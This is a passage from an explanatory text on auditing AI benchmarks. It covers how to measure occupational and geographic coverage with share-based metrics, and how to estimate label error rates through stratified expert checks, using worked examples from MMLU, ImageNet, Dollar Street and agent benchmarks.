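The reference population is O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks, combined with official employment and pay figures. The categories also come from O\*NET rather than from the benchmarks, so a kind of work that no benchmark covers still has its own row, with a count of zero. An auditor could instead group the benchmark items by similarity and name the groups. These categories would fit the items better, but they can't reveal a missing kind of work, because every group contains at least one item.

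O\*NET has its own drawbacks, since it describes American jobs and groups work by occupation, although many occupations share the same activities. Wang and colleagues therefore used two sets of categories. The "domains" start with 23 job families, such as legal work and management, and branch into occupations and then single tasks. The "skills" are O\*NET's work activities, such as getting information, arranged in three layers of 4, 9 and 41 categories.

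The language model GPT-5 sorted the tasks. Given the text of a benchmark task and a list of the categories, it returned every path through the tree that applied, such as one from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing journal entries. To save money, the researchers mapped only 10,288 of the tasks. They sampled the large benchmarks in batches of five tasks until new batches added too few new categories, and most of these benchmarks ended up with 300 tasks.

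That shortcut gives WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, the same weight as Mind2Web, with 1,015. Equal weighting may be fair, since many tasks in the biggest benchmarks are near-repeats, but the resulting shares don't describe the headline total of 72,342 tasks. Sampling can also miss rare categories. If one task in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 300 will include none of its tasks 74% of the time.

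### How one item can cover a category

The study's coverage formula is simple:

coverage = categories with at least one item / all categories

Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. The domain percentages appear to count job families, since every one is a multiple of 1/23. The combined 56.5% is 13/23, and SWE-bench, with its 12 Python projects, has 13.0%, or 3/23. The appendix defines a domain as a job family, though it never says outright that the percentages count families. The paper defines the formula over paths through the tree, which would seem to mean paths down to individual tasks, and O\*NET has 5,806 of those that involve computer use, but the published percentages don't fit that reading. Counting occupations or tasks would almost certainly give much lower coverage.

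In the same test, nearly all the skill figures are multiples of 1/41, as they should be, but those for TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning and Behavioral-1K (44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%) are multiples of 1/9. They seem to count the middle layer of nine skills, so these three benchmarks shouldn't be ranked against the other 40. An auditor can run this test on any coverage table in a few minutes, and should also see whether "coverage" has more than one meaning. For GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, the main text reports a domain coverage of 47.8% and an appendix reports 77.0%. The larger figure rests on Chao1, a method from ecology that uses the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate how many a survey missed. It indicates how completely a sample found the categories present in GDPval, so it doesn't measure how well GDPval covers the job market.

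A single item is enough to cover a category, so coverage can be high even when the examples are badly skewed across categories. Management work makes up 1.4% of the examples, legal work 0.3%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%. The researchers estimate that 88%, 70% and 71% of the work in those families, respectively, is digital, and so within reach of a software agent. Legal work, with roughly 58 examples, adds as much to the coverage figure as computer and mathematical work, which has the large majority of examples. The shares are out of 19,179 "examples", more than the number of tasks the paper mapped, probably because it counts a task once for each domain it touches, which would come to about two domains per mapped task. GDPval alone covers 11 of the 23 families, and the other 42 benchmarks together add two.

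Finer categories make thin coverage visible. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports scores for the O\*NET occupations "represented" in its benchmark and counts how many of each occupation's relevant work activities the items touch. The 13 items for survey researchers, on which the models average 0.93, touch 1 of 11 activities. The 114 items for economists touch 2 of 10. A reader who saw only the occupation and the score might conclude that AI can do a survey researcher's job.

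Assigning whole benchmarks instead of single items gives even looser results. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 benchmarks to the same 41 work activities and finds that they cover 24, whereas Wang and colleagues covered 35 with 43 benchmarks. Some of the difference must come from the choice of benchmarks, since Wang's include simulated social situations and physical work, but the rules for assignment probably matter as much. In the larger study, 21 benchmarks cover "assisting and caring for others", but nine of those are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and answering exam questions about nursing is a weak test of the ability to care for someone.

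### Measures that use shares

Better measures compare w_d, the share of benchmark items in domain d, with p_d, the domain's share of the cases the score should describe. The firm in the first section needed 20% programming, 40% law and 40% management, but the benchmark it looked at had 80%, 10% and 10%.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Categories with an item, divided by all categories | 100% |
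| Weighted coverage | Sum of p_d over the categories with an item | 100% |
| Representation ratio | w_d divided by p_d, for each category | 4 for programming, 0.25 for law and for management |
| Share distance (D) | Half the sum of the absolute differences between w_d and p_d | 0.6 |

Weighted coverage improves on plain coverage when categories are empty, because a missing category with 30% of the cases lowers it more than one with 1%. It still doesn't measure skew among the categories that are present. The representation ratio shows which categories are underrepresented, and D measures the overall mismatch, from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the benchmark and the population have no category in common. Matching the firm's needs would require moving 60% of the benchmark's items to other domains.

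D also limits the damage to a score. Moving an item's weight from one domain to another changes the score by at most the gap between the model's best and worst domain, so

|error from skew| ≤ D × (highest a_d − lowest a_d)

where a_d is the model's accuracy in domain d. For model A, with accuracies from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 points. For model B it is 6 points. Both models reach their limit exactly, because law and management have the same accuracy. An auditor who knows only the shares can still say something useful: if accuracies lie within 10 points of one another, this benchmark's skew cannot distort a score by more than 6.

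All these measures depend on how coarse the categories are. If the firm merges programming with law, D falls from 0.6 to 0.3 even though no item changes. Merging never raises D, so anyone who wants a benchmark to look representative will prefer broad categories. Very narrow categories hold only a handful of items each, so their shares are mostly noise. It is sensible to publish D at two levels of detail.

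### What a check of 90 examples can catch

Wang and colleagues checked GPT-5's sorting by having two people judge whether its assignments for 90 randomly chosen examples were right, wrong, incomplete or excessive. The paper reports 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on skills. Its appendix instead describes three graduate students judging 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The disagreements tended to involve vague tasks. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work because of its subject or as computing because of how someone would do it.

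Agreement of about 90% is enough to support the main finding, since no plausible error rate would hide a heavy concentration in programming. It is much weaker support for the small shares. With 90 examples, the 95% interval around 90.9% runs about 6 points each way. The bigger problem is that a random sample of 90 would probably contain one legal task or none. If GPT-5 overlooked half of the legal tasks, or wrongly labeled as many tasks legal as it correctly found, this check would not detect it, and the 0.3% could be off by a factor of two. The appendix's version, with around 850 examples, would include perhaps five legal tasks.

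The remedy is a stratified audit. The auditor draws examples from each assigned category, say 30 from legal work and 30 from management, and weights the results by the categories' true sizes. Checking only the tasks that the model labelled "legal" reveals which ones don't belong there. To find legal tasks that the model missed, the auditor must also check tasks with other labels, preferably where mistakes seem likely, such as office work that involves contracts.

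Errors can differ sharply between categories. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, tested several ways of finding the country in an image's caption. A standard name tagger, software that marks place names in text, found 57% of the countries in ordinary web captions but 21% in sentences about ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana and Tajikistan. An audit using the tagger would have understated the data's coverage of those countries. Basu and colleagues chose a language model with a database of place names, which did about equally well on both (93% and 91%).

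### Employment, wages or use as the reference

By Wang and colleagues' count, computer and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of US employment. Whether the benchmarks' focus on these jobs is a problem depends on what the score is for.

Counting workers gives every job equal weight, which suits a question about how many people AI might affect. Counting wages (employment times median salary) gives more weight to well-paid work, which suits a question about economic value. In this study, management has too few benchmark tasks by either measure, though the shortfall is larger by wages. Neither measure accounts for how much of the work an agent could do at a computer, so the researchers also had a language model label each O\*NET task as digital or physical. This keeps an audit from faulting web-browsing benchmarks for leaving out physical work such as plumbing.

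Actual use of AI is a third possible reference. Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic have sorted millions of conversations with the company's assistant Claude by occupational task. For a firm that already runs an assistant, its own logs are probably the best reference. But usage logs are a circular reference for the field as a whole, because people stop bringing a system tasks it does badly. If today's models are poor at legal drafting, few lawyers will use them for it, and a benchmark that leaves out legal drafting will wrongly appear to have good coverage.

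A better argument for the present mixture is that software skills carry over, since an agent that can write and run programs can also reconcile accounts or search a set of contracts. Wang and colleagues accept that programming ability may speed up other kinds of work, but reply that general coding tests don't measure what is specific to each field. Their map of categories can't settle the disagreement, which depends on how accurate the models are in each field.

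The available evidence suggests that skill at one kind of task doesn't transfer easily to others. Shibaev and colleagues found that extra training on SWE-bench-style tasks helped little even with other exercises from Django. Wang and colleagues also examined records of agents at work and found them better at self-contained activities, such as analysis and producing output, than at finding information or coordinating with others. Benchmarks largely leave out interaction with other people, which would make agents look more capable than they are. But benchmarks also lean heavily on getting information, another weak point, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate agents' ability overall. Getting information and working with computers dominate the skill counts, yet carry 3.1% and 2.4% of employment weighted by importance. The paper describes the two together as under 5%, though they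 add up to 5.5%. The direct test is to give several models a few hundred legal or managerial tasks and see whether they rank in the same order as on coding benchmarks.

### The countries behind the photographs

Audits of geographic coverage have a longer history, because countries are ready-made categories and population figures are easy to find. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to trace images to their countries in ImageNet and in Open Images, a Google collection of about 9 million photographs. In Open Images, more than 32% of the located images came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%. In ImageNet, about 45% of the located images came from the United States.

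Only about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photographs could be traced to a country, and fewer still in ImageNet. Of those 2 million, 32% were American, so the American share of the whole collection could be anywhere from 7% to 85%, depending on the other 7 million. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end. But the located images aren't a random subset, so an auditor who reports a share should also report how many items had no assigned country.

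Basu and colleagues ran into the same problem with three large sets of captioned web images. The sets are training data, but the method also applies to benchmarks. More than 55% of the captions did not indicate the country, and the rate varied with the subject: 20% for flags in one of the sets, and 83% for kitchens. Among captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America.

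Their work also shows how much the result depends on the reference. In the largest set, a country's number of images followed its total GDP closely (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical order) but its population hardly at all (0.26). The set therefore looks roughly proportional to the world economy but badly out of proportion to the world's population. For eight kinds of object they built a separate reference from real counts, because a landlocked country, for example, shouldn't be expected to have beaches. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the images was less than two thirds of its real share, and overrepresented if it was more than one and a half times its real share. On average, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% were overrepresented. The underrepresented portion was 56.2% for mountains and 4.9% for islands. They found no reliable real-world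 counts for the other 12 objects, and many audits will run into the same problem.

Shankar and colleagues also tested how well models handled pictures from the missing places. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures from their own communities that matched category names. A model trained on ImageNet tended to classify their photographs of bridegrooms as chain mail. Photographs from Ethiopia and Pakistan received less confident scores than American ones. Some of the test images came through web search and an image classifier, which may have removed the hardest cases.

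### Photographs from households around the world

Later tests use photographs collected for the purpose. Dollar Street contains 38,479 pictures of household objects and activities from 63 countries and lists each home's monthly income. *GeoDE* (2023) introduces a dataset of the same name, with about 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, balanced across six world regions.

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 vision models on ImageNet and on Dollar Street's photos of household objects from around the world. For every point gained on ImageNet, models gained about half a point on Dollar Street, against 1.4 points on the usual variations of ImageNet, such as sketches of the same objects. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The best CLIP model, which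 learned from captioned web images, was 17.0 points more accurate on Dollar Street's best region than on its worst, while older ResNet models had an average gap of 14.5 points.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *DINOv3* (2025), on Meta's vision model, reports accuracy 23% lower for low-income than for high-income homes, and a difference of over 14% between Europe and Africa, down from more than 17% for its predecessor. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a gap of 28 to 33 points between income levels, depending on the model's size, which is slightly smaller than before. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how models will do on unfamiliar data, reports that the models its predictor favours improve at every income level but gain more on richer homes. The DINOv3 income gap is a relative drop and the SigLIP 2 gap is a difference in points, so the two figures don't show which model is fairer.

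A dataset can contain objects that its category list omits. In Dollar Street, for example, the label "refrigerator" covers clay pots and cooler boxes as well as refrigerators. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used language models, with some manual correction, to name the object in each Dollar Street photograph. They then checked whether well-known image datasets had categories for the 100 objects that appeared least often, such as the calabash. ImageNet's 1,000 categories included 8 of them, and the nearly 20,000 in Open Images included 61. Dollar Street's own list included 5, so counting labels would put its coverage of these objects at 5%, although its photographs show all 100.

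They propose sorting objects by function, so that a bed, a Nepali charpai and a straw mat all count as things to sleep on. With descriptions based on function, the gap between high and low incomes in how well CLIP matched pictures to text shrank by a median of 6 points. Sorting by function suits a benchmark of whether a model understands what an object is for, but it would be too lenient for a test of naming objects, since a model that called a straw mat a bed would pass. The gap shrank partly because the categories changed, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the model has improved.

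### Exam questions that assume a country

Text rarely has a place of origin that an auditor can look up, so the auditor can instead check what a reader must know to answer each question. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people annotate each one. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators judged that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English.

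Annotators for Global MMLU marked 28% of the MMLU questions they reviewed as requiring cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the questions tied to one region, 84.9% concerned North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Of the questions tied to Western culture, 73.9% were about the United States. Translating MMLU into Swahili leaves this skew in place, and many developers have used such translations to test models in other languages.

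The 28% is an average that weights all subjects equally, because each contributed 50 questions, but MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. Moral Scenarios has about 900 questions, which is roughly 6% of the benchmark but less than 2% of the sample. The annotators marked every question they saw from it, partly because its instructions mention moral standards "in the US". An ordinary MMLU score counts every question once, so subjects should be weighted by size when judging that score, and the extra weight on Moral Scenarios would raise the figure.

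Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the sensitive questions, on the remaining ones, and on the whole sample. Averaged over 42 languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions compared with the whole sample, and 3.4 on the rest. This gap overstates the effect of culture. Scores on the sensitive questions are noisier because there are only 792 of them, compared with 2,058 others. The larger set also makes up 72% of the whole sample, so its ranking could hardly differ much from the whole sample's. The subjects differ as well: 55.8% of the sensitive questions are from the humanities and 2.9% from science and mathematics. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions, probably because they find the humanities easier. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, the sensitive questions were harder instead. A fair test would compare the two kinds within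 each subject.

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, used a more automated method. They read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and analysed the data of 20, linking people and places in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records facts such as gender, religion and location. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, 56% of the named locations were the United States and 9% the United Kingdom. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data. Benchmarks built on Wikipedia mentioned far more men than women. In CommonsenseQA, a simple word search found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". None of the 30 papers listed better social representation as a reason for building the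 benchmark.

The study sets no reference population to compare these shares with, and the right one is not obvious. A trivia benchmark could aim to match the world's population, the people encyclopedias describe, or the questions users ask, and each would lead to a different judgment of the 56% figure. The choice is easier for CommonsenseQA, where an even split between men and women is a reasonable target because nothing in a question about washing clothes depends on whether a man or a woman does it.

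The automatic links need checking too. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, produced 787 entries with a gender, and athletic professions are among the most common occupations for its male characters. But its problems are mostly about invented people buying apples or saving money. The software probably matched their first names to famous people who share them, in which case the gender counts may be roughly right but the occupations meaningless. Reading a few dozen of the matches could show whether this happened.

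### Coverage without categories

A category can have plenty of items that are nearly all alike. In one of the image sets that Basu and colleagues studied, Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because most showed mountains, scenery and bridges. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different items in a set:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i )

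The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities between items, divided by the number of items. Four identical pictures score 1, four completely different ones score 4, and two pairs of identical pictures score 2. The score doesn't require categories, but it also doesn't compare the items with a reference population, so a benchmark full of varied but irrelevant material scores well.

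Nearest-neighbour coverage compares a dataset with a reference set. Muhammad Ferjad Naeem and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to compare artificial images with real ones. In an audit, reference cases replace the real images and benchmark items replace the artificial ones. An encoder, a model that turns each case or item into a list of numbers, places them all in one space where similar ones lie close together. The auditor draws a neighbourhood around each reference case that extends to its k-th nearest other reference case. Coverage is the share of reference cases with at least one benchmark item in their neighbourhood.

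Suppose one number describes each case, the reference cases lie at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and k is 1. Each case's nearest neighbour is 1 away, so each neighbourhood extends 1 to either side. Benchmark items at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 cover the cases at 1, 2 and 3, which is 3 of 6, or 50%. Adding an item at 11 covers the cases at 10, 11 and 12 and raises coverage to 100%. Coverage would still be 100% if the benchmark had a thousand items between 1 and 3 and only one at 11. The measure can reveal gaps that nobody had a category for, but like the count of job families, it doesn't reflect how unevenly the items are spread.

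An unusual patient or dialect can also count as covered by items very different from it, because an isolated reference case has a wide neighbourhood. For example, if a reference case is added at 30 and the nearest other reference case is at 12, its neighbourhood runs from 12 to 48. A benchmark item at 12.5 then covers the case at 30, which is 17.5 away, but not the case at 11, which is 1.5 away.

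A perfect benchmark doesn't score 100% either. Suppose the N reference cases and the M benchmark items are random draws from the same population. A reference case goes uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, out of everything, are all other reference cases. When N is large, this gives

expected coverage ≈ 1 − ( N / (N + M) )^k

If the benchmark items and reference cases come from the same distribution, expected coverage is 97% with equal numbers of each and k = 5, but 50% with k = 1. With 1,000 reference cases, 100 items and k = 5, it is 38%. An auditor should compare measured coverage with this expected value, and should adjust for it when comparing benchmarks of different sizes.

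The reference set can also bias the result. *DIG In* (2023), which applies precision and coverage measures to generated images of places, uses Dollar Street as one of its references. Naming a region in the prompt improved the results for Africa against Dollar Street. The paper attributes this to the dataset's emphasis on low-income, remote homes and its lack of a minimum size for the pictured object. An image generator that produces stereotyped images of Africa could score well against such a reference.

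Another test that needs no categories is to train a classifier to tell benchmark items from reference cases. If it does no better than chance, the two sets are alike in every respect it can detect. *GeoDE* reports that such a classifier distinguished its photographs from Dollar Street's 96.1% of the time, though both sets show household objects from around the world. This result doesn't explain how the sets differ. The classifier might have relied on differences in the objects, or on differences in the cameras or how close people stood that may not matter to the score's reader.

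### Combinations with no items

A benchmark can cover every value of two attributes and still miss a combination of them. Face benchmarks that include women and include dark-skinned people may have very few dark-skinned women. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) gives these counts for Dollar Street images:

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
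|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

Every region and every income level has thousands of images, but none come from low-income homes in Europe. Asia has four times as many images as Europe in this table, although Richards and colleagues describe the number per region as roughly balanced. Incomes differ even more, with 55% of the African images coming from low-income homes and 7% from high-income ones, compared with 0% and 50% in Europe. So a gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street is partly a gap between rich and poor. That may be one reason why the best CLIP model's regional gap was 17.0 points there and only 6.5 on GeoDE, though GeoDE also has different objects and photographs. Comparing only medium-income homes, where Africa and Europe have the same number of images,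 would remove much of the income effect.

A search for such gaps lists the combinations of attribute values with fewer items than some minimum, say 30. It should start with pairs, because if low-income Europe is empty, so is every narrower group inside it, and the report needs only one line for all of them. Searching combinations of many more attributes is pointless, because most will be empty however the benchmark's builders chose the items. Ten attributes with four values each give 720 pairs of values but more than a million combinations of all ten, so a benchmark of 5,000 items would leave over 99% of the full combinations empty.

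An empty combination is not always a fault. Dollar Street's income levels apply to the whole world, and few European homes may fall into the lowest, so the auditor needs to know how common each combination is in the target population. The search also requires that someone has recorded the attributes and that the auditor counts the right unit. Canada has 45 images in Dollar Street, enough to pass a minimum of 30, but according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), all of them come from one household.

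## Checking labels subject by subject

An auditor who knows what a benchmark covers still has to check whether its recorded answers are true. This takes experts in each subject, who usually don't have time to read every item. They can instead use the stratified audit that the last section recommended for checking how a language model had sorted tasks.

### How to run a stratified audit

The auditor first draws items at random within each domain. Builders often add items one source at a time, so the first 100 in the file may all come from the same exam.

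Each expert should then answer the item before seeing the recorded answer, because a plausible label is easy to accept. *MIRROR* (2026), which tests how well language models judge their own abilities, describes a small audit of this kind. One of its authors checked 420 items from six experiments in a file that hid the automated labels, then reconciled the disagreements in a second pass. In the largest group, of 220 items, the author and the labels agreed only 84.1% of the time. All 35 disagreements arose because software had misread a response, not because an item had been misjudged, so the agreement rate alone would have made sound labels look unreliable.

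The expert should also record the type of each fault. In an exam question, the recorded answer may be wrong, several options may be right, no option may be right, or the wording may be too unclear to tell which option is right. A builder can correct a wrong answer quickly, but has to rewrite or drop an unclear question.

An expert who disagrees with the label may also be the one who is wrong. One remedy is to show both answers to a second expert without revealing which came from the benchmark. It also helps to have two experts check some of the same items independently, to see how far the results depend on who did the checking. Raw agreement flatters them when faults are rare. If two reviewers each mark a random 5% of items as faulty, without even reading them, they will still agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

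κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The two careless reviewers would get a kappa of about 0, and reviewers who always agreed would get 1.

Finally, the auditor combines the domains. If domain d has N_d items, of which the experts checked n_d and found a share e_d faulty, and the benchmark has N items in all, the overall fault rate and its standard error are

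e = Σ (N_d / N) × e_d

SE = √( Σ (N_d / N)² × (1 − n_d / N_d) × e_d(1 − e_d) / n_d )

The factor (1 − n_d / N_d) is zero when the experts have checked every item in a domain, because nothing is left to estimate.

The number of items to check depends on the lowest fault rate the auditor wants to rule out. The table gives the rates that remain plausible, at about 95% confidence, when the domain is much larger than the sample.

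| Items checked | Faults found | Plausible fault rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | up to about 15% |
| 50 | 0 | up to about 6% |
| 100 | 0 | up to about 3% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 100 | 57 | 47% to 67% |

When the experts find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. Twenty clean items can still come from a subject with many faulty labels. If 15% of the labels were faulty, a random draw of 20 would include none of them about 4% of the time, and if 10% were faulty, 12% of the time.

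### One hundred questions from each MMLU subject

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known audit of this kind. It examines MMLU, whose questions students helped collect from free online sources. The audited sample, MMLU-Redux, has 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, or 5,700 of the 14,042 test questions. Reviewers searched the web for each question's original source. If they found it, they compared its answer with MMLU's before making a decision. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites and in similar places, and could mark the question as needing a specialist. The audit was not blind, because reviewers could see MMLU's answer throughout.

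The table shows some of the subjects. The last column multiplies the fault rate by the subject's size.

| Subject | Questions | Faulty in 100 | Unclear question or options | No correct option | Several correct options | Wrong recorded answer | Estimated faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 95 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 42 |
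| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 276 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 78 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| All 57 subjects, weighted by size | 14,042 | 6.49% | 2.91% | 0.62% | 1.54% | 1.42% | 912 |

The weighted overall error rate of 6.49% is the relevant one for an ordinary MMLU score. Without weights, 338 of the 5,700 checked questions were faulty, or 5.9%. People still quote a figure of more than 9%, which comes from an earlier stage when the reviewers had covered only 30 subjects, including the worst ones, such as virology and college chemistry.

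Virology got the most attention, but professional law probably contains nearly three times as many faulty questions because it is nine times as large. By the formula above, the 6.49% estimate has a standard error of about 0.48 points, for a range of roughly 5.5% to 7.4%, and law alone accounts for about 70% of the variance. Checking another 100 law questions would cut the standard error to about 0.38, while checking the other 66 virology questions would barely change it. If the reviewers had known the fault rates in advance and checked more questions in large subjects with many faults, roughly 1,700 checks would have given the same overall precision as 5,700. But they would have learned much less about the small subjects, and they found virology's high fault rate by checking the same number of questions in every subject.

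Reviewers marked only 1.42% of MMLU's questions as having a plainly wrong recorded answer. The true share may be a little higher, because they judged the wording first and assigned each question one type of fault, so a muddled question with a wrong answer counts only as muddled.

The causes differ by subject:

- Many of the virology questions came from the student resources of a textbook, and the wrong answers are often on simple points, which suggests that software misread the source. On one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the recorded answer is to send in EU and US army teams.
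- In college chemistry, software split questions that ran over several lines. Part of the question became option A, and the real option D disappeared.
- In formal logic the mistakes were already in the source. One question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing.
- Professional law questions often fail to name a jurisdiction and assume American law, a cultural assumption of the kind that Singh and colleagues measured. This may be why so many have more than one defensible answer.
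- Some econometrics questions refer to a numbered equation that is nowhere in the question.

Other faults are hard to attribute. For questions about global facts, the reviewers sometimes found that reputable sources disagreed, for instance on how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013. An expert working blind would have marked the label right or wrong depending on which source they used.

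### What the faulty virology labels did to scores

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.57 on all the checked virology questions and 0.93 on the 43 sound ones, which moved it from 16th place to first. The formula for faulty labels in the first section, S = (1 − r) × a + r × m, gives the rate m at which the model matched the faulty labels:

0.57 = 0.43 × 0.93 + 0.57 × m, so m ≈ 0.30

The model was right on 40 of the 43 sound questions and matched the recorded answer on about 17 of the 57 faulty ones. The rate on the faulty questions, about 30%, is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but the comparison is only approximate. With so few questions, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

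The rate also averages over different kinds of fault. A model that knows virology should rarely match the 33 wrong answers. On the other 24 faulty questions, the recorded answer may be one of several correct ones, or the one the writer of a poorly worded question intended, and a good model would often choose it. If Llama matched 17 of those 24 and none of the 33, m would still be 0.30 without any guessing.

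The jump from 16th place to first is weaker evidence than it looks. In an earlier comparison of ten models by the same researchers, every model got between 36 and 40 of the 43 sound questions right, so a single question could move a model several places. The original ranking was also unreliable, since the same ten models scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on the full 100 questions. The audit does establish that the original virology scores underestimated all ten models by around 30 percentage points.

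Gema and colleagues also found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answers during training. The types of fault point instead to ordinary subject knowledge. Several options are correct in 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 in formal logic, so a model that knows the subject can often match the recorded answer. Memorisation would be easier to detect on questions with a wrong recorded answer, but the checks found only three of those in the two subjects combined.

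Later audits have taken more care in assigning checkers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks, and each problem went to someone from its subfield. The auditor first decided whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct. If not, the team dropped the problem or, in two of the benchmarks, repaired it where possible, for example by adding a missing boundary condition. If both were sound, the auditor decided whether the model or the automatic grader was wrong.

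Separating the grader's mistakes from the benchmark's is an improvement. But the physicists classified every case as a benchmark, grader or model error, so they seem to have reviewed only answers that the grader had marked wrong. Such an audit finds errors that lowered models' scores but misses those that raised them. The corrected scores will tend to be too high, though perhaps not by much if strong models rarely match a wrong reference answer by accident.

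### Wild animals in ImageNet

MMLU's faults came mostly from copying and careless wording, whereas the people who confirmed ImageNet's wildlife labels didn't know the animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts with at least graduate training in the relevant group of animals. The experts checked all 13,450 validation images from the 269 wild animal classes, at a total cost of nearly $10,000.

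Reviewers judged 12.3% of the images to be mislabeled. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and the errors were concentrated in particular classes. At least half the images were mislabeled in 16 classes, and 90% or more were mislabeled in five of those.

| Class | Images wrong | What many of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
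| Goldfinch (*Carduelis carduelis*) | 90% | American goldfinches, a different species |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

These mistakes follow from how the builders collected the pictures. The black-footed ferret is endangered and nocturnal, so few people have photographed one. An image search for its name probably returned pet ferrets, which the Mechanical Turk workers then accepted. The name "kit fox" is also ambiguous, because a young fox of any species is called a kit.

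Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet's validation images, and the label errors among them amount to about 3.3% of the whole set. A random check of 100 images from all 1,000 classes would find about three of these errors, and the auditor would learn nothing about the ferret labels. Nearly all of those labels are wrong, so a model that identifies ferrets correctly would score close to zero on that class.

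The experts' figures may slightly understate the label errors, because the experts saw each label when judging whether it matched the animal, and the label stood when their votes tied. Two or three experts independently checked most groups, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance. Only one expert checked one of the two sets of bird classes.

Relabelling would not fix all of these problems. Some images labelled "crane" show a species of egret that has its own ImageNet class, and these are easy to move to that class. But many mislabelled images show species that are not in ImageNet, so even the researchers who relabelled the whole validation set had no correct class to give them. The experts also found that 11.9% of the wildlife classes overlap with another. For example, "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, is a separate class from "African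 elephant", although most tuskers are African elephants.

### Letting a model point to suspicious labels

Specialists can look at 13,450 pictures. For larger collections, researchers have looked for ways to let a model pick out the labels worth checking. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe and which is available as the software package cleanlab. It needs only the labels and a classifier, and works in five steps:

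1. Split the data into four parts. Train the classifier on three and have it give, for every item in the fourth, a probability for each class. Repeat until every item has probabilities from a classifier that never saw it.
2. Compute a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the items that carry its label.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the one with the highest probability. Count the item in a table, in the row for its recorded label and the column for this likely class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the item out.
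4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label.
5. Treat the items that fall outside the diagonal of the table as suspected errors, and list those first for which the classifier most strongly prefers another class to the recorded one.

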